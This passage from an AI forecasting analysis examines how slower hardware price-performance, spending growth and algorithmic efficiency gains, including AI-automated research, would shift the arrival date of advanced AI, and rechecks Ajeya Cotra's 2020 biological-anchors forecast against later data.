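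Newer models also need less training compute because they generate more tokens per answer. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one performed better with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But it used so many more tokens per answer that it cost more to run, and a measure based on training compute doesn't include that extra cost.

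Post-training causes a similar problem. Scher's data include the benefits of post-training but mostly leave out the compute it used, which he thinks was under 10% of pre-training compute for nearly all the models. If he is right, leaving it out distorts his figures only slightly, but the error would grow as developers put more compute into post-training. Developers may also have tuned later models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it was.

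Better data also lowers the compute requirement, and most estimates count it as algorithmic progress. *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that efficiency gains of tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different. It argues that better data explains much of the gain. The offset rule works the same way whether the saving comes from data or algorithms. However, developers have to pay for data, and if that money comes out of the budget for chips, the forecaster should assume slower growth in chip spending.

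### The rate to use in the rule

The offset rule needs a measure of frontier progress, meaning the yearly fall in the total training compute required to reach a capability that no model has reached yet. The total should include post-training and the training of any model the developer distils from. The measure should exclude cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, which the calculation already counts under price-performance. It should compare models that cost about the same to run, or count the extra running cost separately.

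No published estimate meets this definition exactly, because developers rarely disclose post-training compute and nobody can observe how a much larger model would have performed with old methods. The 6-fold estimate comes fairly close, because it compares record-setting models and leaves out those known to be distilled. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a personal best guess of about 10-fold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). All three estimates exceed the rate Cotra assumed in 2020.

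The figures from *The Price of Progress* are useful for a different forecast, which is how many copies of a trained system a budget can run. Genewein and colleagues use them this way, combining hardware gains with a threefold yearly gain in running efficiency and rounding the result down to fourfold a year. They calculate that at this rate a workload costing $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. The threefold gain is close to the 2.7-fold estimate for pre-training partly by coincidence, since the two measure different costs over different years.

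The 3.8-fold target depends on how fast algorithms would have improved anyway, so the several central estimates above it don't show that algorithms have already offset the hardware slowdown. If the true rate was 6-fold all along, the wait was shorter than 5.9 years to begin with, and keeping the earlier date would take a 7.6-fold rate. The table applies this to the running example, again as arithmetic on assumed inputs and not as a forecast.

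| Algorithmic gain per year | Years at 1.4-fold price-performance | Years at 1.1-fold | Extra wait (years) | Gain needed to remove the extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 7.1 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 2.5-fold |
| 3-fold | 5.9 | 6.5 | 0.7 | 3.8-fold |
| 6-fold | 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 7.6-fold |
| 10-fold | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 12.7-fold |
| 50-fold | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 64-fold |

A forecaster who assumed 3-fold algorithmic progress when the true rate was 6-fold would have predicted a wait of 5.9 years, but the gap would close in 4.9 years even with slower hardware. An error in the algorithmic rate can therefore matter more than the hardware slowdown. The table's figures also depend on each rate holding if compute grew more slowly, although all the measurements come from years of rapid compute growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that algorithmic progress could stall without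 such growth.

Existing methods could easily miss an increase from 3-fold to 3.8-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested whether the rate had changed after each year from 2016 to 2020. It usually found slightly faster progress afterwards, but had too little data to rule out modest changes. Several years could therefore pass before the efficiency data showed whether algorithms were offsetting the hardware slowdown.

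## Whether algorithms can improve faster when compute slows

The offset rule gives the rate at which algorithms would have to improve if hardware slowed, but using it means assuming that slower hardware doesn't affect algorithmic progress. Researchers need chips to train models when they test new algorithms, and some algorithms only help in large training runs. If compute grows more slowly, algorithmic progress could drop below threefold a year, when the running example requires 3.8-fold.

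### A model in which research runs on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what would follow if experiment compute were the only input to research. They start with an AI model's time horizon, Y, which depends on its effective training compute:

**Y = F(A × C)**

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and F can be any smooth function. Experiments improve efficiency, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find:

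**growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β**

E is experiment compute, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If A grows faster than that, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and A's growth slows. If A grows more slowly, its growth speeds up. Whitfill and colleagues think growth in A takes only months to settle when compute is growing as fast as it has been.

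If experiment compute and training compute grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into:

**growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute**

Here γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from a 1% rise in training compute. Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies γ was constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45. If λ/β were 1, each doubling of compute would then add 0.9 doublings to the time horizon, half from larger training runs and half from better algorithms.

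One test of whether γ is constant used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. If γ is constant, a graph of time horizon against compute should be a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within families (R² = 0.906). The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest. Correcting for this raised R² to 0.949.

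This check shows that time horizons rise steadily with compute when algorithms stay the same, but it doesn't support the other part of the argument, that algorithmic progress would slow if compute growth did. The historical record can't settle that either, because compute grew steadily over time, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of time itself. The same problem arises in comparing Moore's law with Wright's law. Whitfill and colleagues call their assumption about research plausible but contestable, and acknowledge that it rules out AI systems speeding up research without more chips.

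### What the model implies for dates

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025. On those plans, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. AI systems that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they arrive seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because the 80% milestone is further away, so more of the progress towards it happens after compute has slowed. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that computing per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so slower spending causes the whole delay, and slower hardware improvement would add to it.

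Both of the forecast's inputs are now out of date. METR, the research organisation that measures time horizons, has since recorded much longer time horizons than the forecast's seven-month doubling time would give, and OpenAI's plans have changed. If AI reaches one-month tasks before compute slows, the slowdown can't delay that milestone. The relation between the two growth rates is therefore more useful than the forecast's dates.

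Whitfill and colleagues also tried two variations. In the first, research progress depends on human researchers as well as compute. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, and labour is estimated to have two-thirds of the weight in the company's research. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. In the second, γ falls as compute grows, which fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better. The delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability then rises from two years to seven, because reaching any given horizon takes more compute.

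### The running example when algorithms slow too

Suppose price-performance in the running example grows 1.1-fold a year and spending 1.03-fold. Compute growth falls from 1.81 doublings a year to 0.18, a tenth of its old rate. If algorithmic progress is proportional to compute growth, its doublings per year also fall to a tenth, which slows it from threefold a year to 1.12-fold, and the 5.9-year wait becomes 59 years. The offset rule requires algorithmic progress to speed up to 9.3-fold a year, but here it slows down.

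The table compares three assumptions about algorithms. In the middle one, research depends one-third on compute and two-thirds on staff, and the number of staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. The formula is scaled to give threefold progress before the slowdown. All the figures are calculated from assumed inputs and are not forecasts.

| Yearly growth in price-performance and spending | Years if algorithms are unaffected | Years if research needs staff and compute | Years if algorithms slow in proportion |
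|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold and 2.5-fold | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 1.1-fold and 2.5-fold | 6.5 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 1.4-fold and 1.5-fold | 7.5 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 1.4-fold and 1.03-fold | 9.4 | 13.5 | 20 |
| 1.1-fold and 1.03-fold | 11.3 | 21 | 59 |

While spending is growing quickly, it matters little whether algorithmic progress slows along with compute. The hardware slowdown delays the date by eight months if algorithms are unaffected and by 17 months if they slow in proportion. Once spending has nearly stopped growing, the same slowdown delays it by 1.9 years if algorithms are unaffected and by 39 years if they slow in proportion. In the 39-year case, the date depends almost entirely on chip prices, as it did for Moravec, because price-performance provides most of the growth in compute and compute drives algorithmic progress.

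Staff growth makes little difference when compute growth halves, the case Whitfill and colleagues considered, but it cuts the wait from 59 years to 21 when compute growth falls to a tenth. Developers might not keep hiring at the old rate, though, if their spending had stopped growing.

The 59-year estimate is also too long because algorithmic progress would slow gradually. Developers would keep improving efficiency for a while using the experiment compute they already had. If β is 1, the rate of algorithmic progress takes about a year to halve, and the wait is about 49 years. If β is 0.5, meaning ideas get harder to find more slowly, the wait is about 40 years.

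### A cut in compute is different from slower growth

In a 2026 estimate made with the AI Futures Model, suddenly cutting a developer's R&D compute to a tenth makes AI progress about 6 times slower in the median simulation, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. R&D compute here means all the chips that run experiments, automated researchers and final training runs.

A simplified calculation shows where a number like 6 comes from. Let T be the FLOP a developer spends on training each year, S the efficiency of its software, and Q its accumulated effective compute, which stands for capability. Each year adds T × S to Q, so Q grows at a rate of T × S/Q. Better software increases the effective compute gained from future training, but not from FLOP already spent.

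If T stays fixed, Q eventually grows at the same rate as S. If software improved faster than that, T × S/Q would rise until capability caught up. So at any given capability, the growth rate of software equals T × S/Q.

Suppose two developers have the same capability, but one has a tenth of the compute and progresses N times more slowly. The slower developer's T × S/Q must be N times smaller. Its T is ten times smaller and its Q is the same, so its S must be 10/N times larger. With less compute, it needs better software to reach the same capability.

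Software improves at a rate proportional to research effort divided by S^r, where r measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The cut immediately divides research effort by a factor ρ. The need for better software then makes further progress harder by a factor of (10/N)^r. Together these give N = ρ × (10/N)^r, or:

**N = (ρ × 10^r)^(1/(1 + r))**

If ideas don't get harder to find, r is zero and N equals ρ. If they get harder to find extremely quickly, N approaches 10. The modellers' surveys and interviews suggest that ten times as much experiment compute multiplies research effort by about 2.5. With ρ at 2.5, N is 5 when r is 1, about 6 when r is 1.7, and 7.9 when r is 5.

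The calculation assumes that research responds to compute in the same way across the whole tenfold range and that training is one continuous run. Developers sometimes restart from scratch, which would take especially long with a tenth of the compute, so a real cut might slow them somewhat more than calculated. Most of the uncertainty in N comes from the current rate of software progress.

The estimate compares two developers whose compute has stopped growing, one at its full level and one at a tenth of it. In the running example, compute keeps growing, but more slowly, so multiplying the example's 5.9 years by six would be a mistake. If price-performance growth falls from 1.4-fold to 1.1-fold a year, developers take about nine and a half years to fall tenfold behind the old trend, which is longer than the whole wait. If spending growth also falls to 1.03-fold a year, they fall tenfold behind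 in two years.

A one-time tenfold cut in compute, followed by growth at the old rate, would also cause less delay than a long slowdown. The cut would add 3.3 doublings to the gap, or about one year in the running example, and the lost research would add a further delay. Slower growth in both price-performance and spending adds more than five years, even if algorithms keep improving threefold a year.

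The effect of a compute slowdown also depends on when it starts. In one run of the AI Futures Model with fixed settings, an AI system that can replace a developer's whole programming staff arrives in 2030. It arrives in 2039 if experiment and training compute stop growing at the start of 2027, and in March 2031 if they stop growing at the start of 2029. A halt in growth has little effect at first because developers keep all the chips they have.

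### Gains that appear only at scale

Compute could also limit algorithmic progress because some improvements help more in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without each of several improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Together, the improvements they tested cut compute needs by less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for sparse models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to about 76-fold.

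They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older network design, at several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated that, at a typical large training budget for 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training text, which also matters more at scale, reduced it another 3.7-fold. Smaller improvements brought the total reduction to 3,360-fold, but the switch to transformers and the better balance accounted for 88% of the doublings in efficiency.

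On this evidence, growing compute accounts for some of what looks like steady algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that modern transformers' advantage over LSTMs grew 63% a year as training compute grew 4.1-fold a year. If the advantage depends only on compute, it would grow 54% a year at the running example's original compute growth of 3.5-fold a year, 42% if hardware improved more slowly, and 4% if spending growth also fell to 1.03-fold a year.

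The gap in the running example is measured with today's algorithms. Today's models are already transformers, so a growing advantage over LSTMs doesn't help close it. In the same calculation, sparse transformers stay about twice as efficient as ordinary ones at every scale, so scaling up yields no progress when measured against ordinary transformers. Part of the historical threefold rate may therefore not apply to the running example, even if compute keeps growing quickly.

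These results depend on a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and small errors in the LSTMs' trend would change the totals considerably. The results also leave a 6.5-fold gain unexplained. The study stops at 2023, before reasoning models, so it doesn't show whether recent gains depend on scale in the same way.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an extreme version of the idea, in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the level of algorithms, A. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A tenfold leaves capability at 10,000 because T is still 100, but raising T tenfold as well brings it to a million. Nobody claims that AI works exactly like this, but if it works partly like this, developers could find better algorithms during a compute slowdown and not get their full value until compute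 grows.

### How much compute new ideas need

Barnett (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the original researchers used. Nine took almost none, mainly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips, while training Grok 4 took about 12 million times as much compute.

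About half of the innovations Barnett examined would have been possible for researchers limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Researchers might also use scarce compute more carefully, for example by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner.

However, the catalogue leaves out failed experiments and often the later tests of an idea at larger scale. It also counts innovations without weighing their benefits. The transformer took little compute to develop, but most of its advantage appeared only in much larger runs. Barnett's results are therefore compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, since researchers may come up with an idea using little compute and still need a great deal to find out how good it is.

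The compute used to develop innovations that needed a significant amount has also been rising, by 2.53-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. Grok 4's training compute would be enough for 500 projects of that size, so a large developer could still run many. Barnett thinks researchers used more compute at least partly because they had more, in which case they might manage with less. But if ideas that need little compute are running out, slower growth in compute would limit algorithmic progress more each year.

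Company records might show which explanation is right. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They wanted to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers' work can replace compute. If compute is fixed, enough extra research labour can keep speeding up progress when σ is above 1, but the speed eventually reaches a ceiling when σ is below 1.

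As computing became cheaper relative to researchers' wages, AI companies used much more of it per employee. This suggests that computing and researchers are good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58. But training runs also grew much larger. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, yet companies didn't shift their spending towards researchers. On this view, σ is about zero, and extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

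Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points and no direct data on research compute. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. An Epoch AI estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead says that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the ratio changed over time, their near-zero estimate of σ could be badly wrong.

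Even if σ is near zero, slower hardware wouldn't necessarily slow algorithmic progress. The number of near-frontier experiments a developer can run is its research compute divided by the size of its largest training runs. If both grow more slowly, that number stays the same. In the model behind the 59-year wait, however, progress depends on total experiment compute, regardless of the size of the largest runs.

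### The case that labour can replace compute

Tom Davidson, who had earlier built a model of AI takeoff, argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that limited compute need not stop AI systems from greatly accelerating research. He starts with the standard objection. If labour and compute matter equally at first and σ is below 1, then even unlimited research labour can speed up progress by at most:

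**2^(σ/(1 − σ))**

Economists' estimates for other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87. The low end implies a ceiling of about twice the current speed, and the high end implies about a hundred times. An estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing implies a ceiling of five or six times the current speed.

Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They come from small changes in the ratio of workers to equipment, while AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. They also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best at their company rather than the typical one. Firms also find new ways to work when one input becomes abundant, so substituting it for other inputs tends to be easier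 in the long run.

More efficient algorithms also let researchers run more experiments with the same compute. If a model takes half as much compute to train, they can run twice as many experiments at that level of capability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson answers that the world's AI compute could support fewer of these large experiments over the previous ten years, because training runs grew faster than the compute supply, but this didn't slow algorithmic progress.

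He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute would hardly limit research until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow by a factor of 100,000 in under a year without more hardware. That factor equals 16.6 doublings, most of the 19.9 in the running example. Growth that fast would make the price of chips nearly irrelevant to the date.

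Davidson's range for σ is a judgement, based largely on considering what unlimited researchers could do and deciding that ceilings below tenfold were implausible. But offsetting slower hardware takes a much smaller increase than those he considered. In the running example, algorithms must provide 22% more doublings a year if only hardware slows, and about twice as many if spending slows too. Even the lowest estimates of σ allow a 22% increase, but sustaining it for years is difficult because research effort has to keep rising as ideas get harder to find.

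### AI systems as researchers

AI systems that do research could supply that extra effort. In the version of the running example where research depends on both staff and compute, research labour grows 1.6-fold a year. To keep the 5.9-year date with slower hardware, it would have to grow 2.3-fold a year, which hiring alone could perhaps achieve for a while. If spending growth also fell to 1.03-fold a year, research labour would have to grow 8.5-fold a year, or about 300,000-fold over the whole period, which would be possible only with automation.

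Developers already appear to be using AI heavily for this work. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April 2026, its Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers in 64% of comparisons of research decisions, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

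None of these figures directly measures how much faster algorithms are improving. More code may not mean more discoveries, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff estimated a gain of about fourfold from Mythos Preview. Models do well on optimisation problems with a clear score but often fail at complex debugging.

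Whether algorithmic progress could keep accelerating on its own depends on how much each improvement speeds up further research. According to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, returns to research must be high enough to outweigh both the growing difficulty of finding improvements and the waste when many researchers work in parallel. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* attempts a rough calculation with Epoch AI's capability index.

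On that index, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown roughly threefold a year, which suggests that doubling research inputs eventually doubles efficiency. For progress to accelerate without more compute or staff, those 4.5 points must therefore make research at least twice as productive, so each point has to raise productivity by about 15%. The best available estimate is 9% per point, which assumes that AI made research four times as productive as scores rose 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, so the true figure is probably below 9%.

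The threshold is uncertain because it depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms have been improving sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, while research inputs grew threefold, the threshold drops to about 9%. At tenfold a year, it is about 7%. The gain per point also seems to be rising. So far, the evidence leans slightly against self-sustaining acceleration.

Even before the latest models came out, forecasters considered a large acceleration possible but unlikely. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. If the growth rate tripled from the start, the wait in the running example would fall from 5.9 years to about two.

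An acceleration could also end quickly. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they cut that part's compute to almost nothing, training becomes at most twice as efficient. Tadepalli models research in a similar way, as a set of tasks that must all be done, so the tasks only people can do limit overall progress. More capable AI systems reduce the number of such tasks, while more efficient ones do more research per chip. Tadepalli's model doesn't cover the compute that experiments need.

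Automated researchers also need chips. A developer that gives them more of its research compute has less left for experiments, unless it buys more chips or reduces the compute each researcher needs. Slower hardware progress would limit both the number of automated researchers and the number of experiments they could run. The 2.3-fold growth in research labour still looks achievable, since better software can reduce the compute needed per researcher. Sustaining 8.5-fold growth for almost six years would be far harder with compute growing only 13% a year.

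## Cotra's 2020 forecast checked against the outcome

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report is the best-known forecast of this kind. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors* (2022). It is too early to say whether 2052 is wrong, but several years of data now show that one of the growth rates assumed in the forecast was far too low.

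### The inputs

Cotra multiplied FLOP per dollar, spending on a single training run, and algorithmic efficiency. Each grows at a constant exponential rate and then levels off, as *Transformative AI and Compute* explains. The table uses 2020 dollars.

| Input | Cotra's value |
|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years |
| Maximum FLOP per dollar | 10²⁴ |
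| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion |
| Doubling time of that cost after 2025 | 2 years |
| Maximum cost of a run | 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which grows 3% a year |
| Time for the compute requirement to halve | 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor |
| Maximum gain from algorithms | 100-fold to 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor |

Going from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar takes 21 doublings. At 2.5 years per doubling, the price trend would have to continue for 53 years, until 2078.

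Cotra listed sources for a 144-fold gain in FLOP per dollar over roughly the first 20 years. She expected a factor of 3 from better transistors, 6 from chips designed for deep learning, and 8 from savings that become possible once chip designs change more slowly, such as spreading research costs over more years of sales. Together these provide 7.2 doublings from the 2020 level of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Reaching her maximum after that takes a further factor of about 70,000, or 16 doublings.

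Cotra's 2.5-year halving time was a compromise. Prices had halved only every three to four years between 2008 and 2018, but she also gave weight to the faster long-term trend and to the strong performance of Nvidia's new A100 chip. Matthew Barnett, one of the researchers behind Epoch's Direct Approach, thought her figure was too optimistic. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, he expected prices to keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly.

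### How the inputs lead to 2052

Cotra's inputs for 2025, 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar and $1 billion of spending, give a largest training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Her medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or about 5 × 10³³ by 2025 if the requirement halves every two years. The largest run would then be 23.7 doublings short. Falling hardware prices close 0.4 doublings of that gap a year, rising spending 0.5 and better algorithms 0.5, so the gap would close in just under 17 years.

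Two of the limits delay the date slightly, to 2043. Algorithms reach their maximum gain for this anchor, a factor of a thousand, in about 2040. Spending reaches 1% of GDP in 2042, assuming American GDP was $21 trillion in 2020.

The table shows the same calculation for each anchor, with and without price-performance growth slowing to 1.1-fold a year from 2025. The dates are calculated from Cotra's rounded inputs. The calculation assumes that growth stops suddenly at each limit, so the dates only approximate those in her spreadsheet.

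| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight | Date with prices halving every 2.5 years | Date with 1.1-fold growth in price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2027 | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 2035 | 2038 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 2042 | 2052 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2043 | 2070 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2062 | After 2100 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2077 | After 2100 |

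The weights here come from Alexander. Epoch AI's summary, which the earlier table of anchors follows, swaps the weights on the short and long horizons, and three of its medians differ from his by up to a factor of ten.

Each date is the year by which half of that anchor's probability has accumulated. By 2043, the total probability is roughly 40%, made up of most of the weight on the two lowest anchors and about half of the weight on the next two. After that, spending grows only as fast as GDP and algorithms have little room left to improve, so the total takes most of another decade to reach 50%.

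### What happened to the inputs

Cotra's forecast of physical compute was very close. Her inputs give 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest training run of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶. This was partly luck, because two errors offset each other. Grok 4's chip time cost about $490 million, half what she expected, but each dollar bought about 10¹⁸ FLOP, two and a half times what she expected.

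Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a 2025 review by John Crox that compares the growth rates Cotra and Tom Davidson assumed with later data from Epoch AI. By Alexander's account, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on prices and spending, although they didn't account for training runs getting longer. They expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch's figure was threefold. That error accounts for 1.2 of the 1.6 doublings a year they missed.

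Crox gives somewhat different figures, with actual growth at about 12-fold a year and expected growth, taken from Davidson's model, at 2.5-fold. Cotra's inputs imply growth of 2.3-fold to 2.6-fold a year after 2025 but much faster growth before then, because she expected the cost of the largest run to rise from about $1 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025. The 3.6-fold figure therefore only roughly summarizes what she expected. The algorithmic error is large with either set of figures.

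Cotra's halving times imply 1.4 to 2.5 doublings of algorithmic efficiency between 2020 and 2025, while threefold annual growth implies 7.9. The threefold rate is uncertain, and if the true rate was higher, her forecast was off by more.

### Why the algorithmic rate was too low

Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She chose a slower rate for her forecast because image recognition has clear benchmarks on which many researchers try directly to improve results, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative system. She also thought such a system might require advances on several separate problems.

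Alexander argues that the bias was in the opposite direction. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the improvements, while harder tasks left more room for progress. Without Cotra's adjustment, a 16-month halving time still gives only 1.7-fold growth a year, so her source explains more of the error than her adjustment does. She had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

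A commenter under Alexander's post suggested another explanation, that social pressure might have favoured an answer around 2050. If so, a better algorithmic estimate would have led Cotra to change some other input. Alexander replied that she had little freedom here, because almost no other research on the question existed. The commenter pointed out that when Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022, she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress.

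Nobody can settle that from the published numbers, but Cotra's model left plenty of room for judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked on *AI 2027*, recalls putting his own values into her spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of about 2030.

### Where the corrected date comes from

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox enters Epoch's numbers, and concludes that correcting the algorithmic rate alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. Crox's calculation doesn't show the effect of that correction alone, because he also changed the compute requirement.

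According to Crox, Davidson's model originally predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Updating the growth rates alone moved that to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a reduction of 12 doublings, which alone moved the original date to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028. He then built three scenarios, two of which assume that growth slows. The mean date across all three is 2030.

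The lower requirement rests on a judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Crox considered values from 1% to 10% plausible and acknowledged that lowering the requirement was more debatable than the first change. Because the 2030 date comes from another model with uncertain inputs, it can't show that Cotra's forecast was wrong.

Correcting a single rate in Cotra's model can also leave the forecast dates unchanged. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year from 2020 but its limits stay the same, the medium-horizon date is still 2043. Efficiency gains reach their thousandfold limit in 2026 instead of 2040, but the rest of the increase still depends on hardware prices and spending. The long-horizon and evolution dates don't change either. Removing the limit as well brings the medium-horizon date forward to 2032.

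Cotra's limits on total efficiency gains mattered as much as the rate of growth. Efficiency that triples every year grows 243-fold in five years, which is more than the hundredfold gain she allowed through 2100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. She could reply that predicting text more efficiently is not the same as training a transformative system more efficiently, which is why she set a separate limit for each anchor.

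### The objection about Moore's law

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model amounted mostly to an assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, someone can eventually afford almost any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution. To show this, nostalgebraist changed only the model's total future gain in FLOP per dollar.

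| Total gain in FLOP per dollar | Chance of transformative AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| 144 × 6, or about 860-fold | 52% |
| 144 × 600, or about 86,000-fold | 66% |
| 144 × 60,000, or about 8.6 million-fold | 78% |

The last row is close to Cotra's own assumption. One later critic misread the first row as the result of a 144-fold gain, so a further factor of six seemed to add 18 percentage points. Paul Christiano, who had assisted Cotra with the report and disclosed that he was married to her, corrected the mistake on LessWrong. Each tenfold gain adds about 6 or 7 points throughout the table, as expected from a model that spreads its probability over some 20 orders of magnitude.

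Christiano also thought the objection overstated the importance of hardware. Moving from 34% to 78% takes a change of seven orders of magnitude, and he argued that physics and past trends make the real uncertainty smaller than that. The change also wouldn't have a similar effect on the chances over the next 10 or 20 years.

He is right about the early dates. If price-performance had grown only 1.1-fold a year from 2025, developers would have lost 1.6 doublings by 2031. At 6 percentage points per order of magnitude, that would reduce Cotra's 10% probability by about 3 points. But by 2052 they would have lost 7.1 doublings, which would reduce her 50% probability by roughly 13 points. The objection therefore affects her headline date, and the later part of the distribution even more. In the table of anchors, slower price-performance growth delays the short-horizon date by three years and the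 medium-horizon date by 27.

Falling prices matter more for later dates because the other two sources of growth reach their limits. Falling prices supply 7.5 of the 23.7 doublings needed after 2025 for the medium-horizon anchor, and 21 of the 45 needed for the evolution anchor.

Alexander answers that continued hardware progress is only one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor hits Earth first. The comparison is weak because, unlike a meteor strike, an interruption in a 53-year price trend is plausible. The energy limit gives a specific reason to doubt that progress will continue. At the limit's central estimate, ordinary CMOS would fall short of Cotra's maximum by a factor of about 100, even if chips were free.

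On her trend, prices would reach that energy limit in about 2061. If they stopped falling there, the long-horizon date would move from 2062 to about 2071 and the evolution date would move past 2100, but the dates for the four lower anchors would not change.

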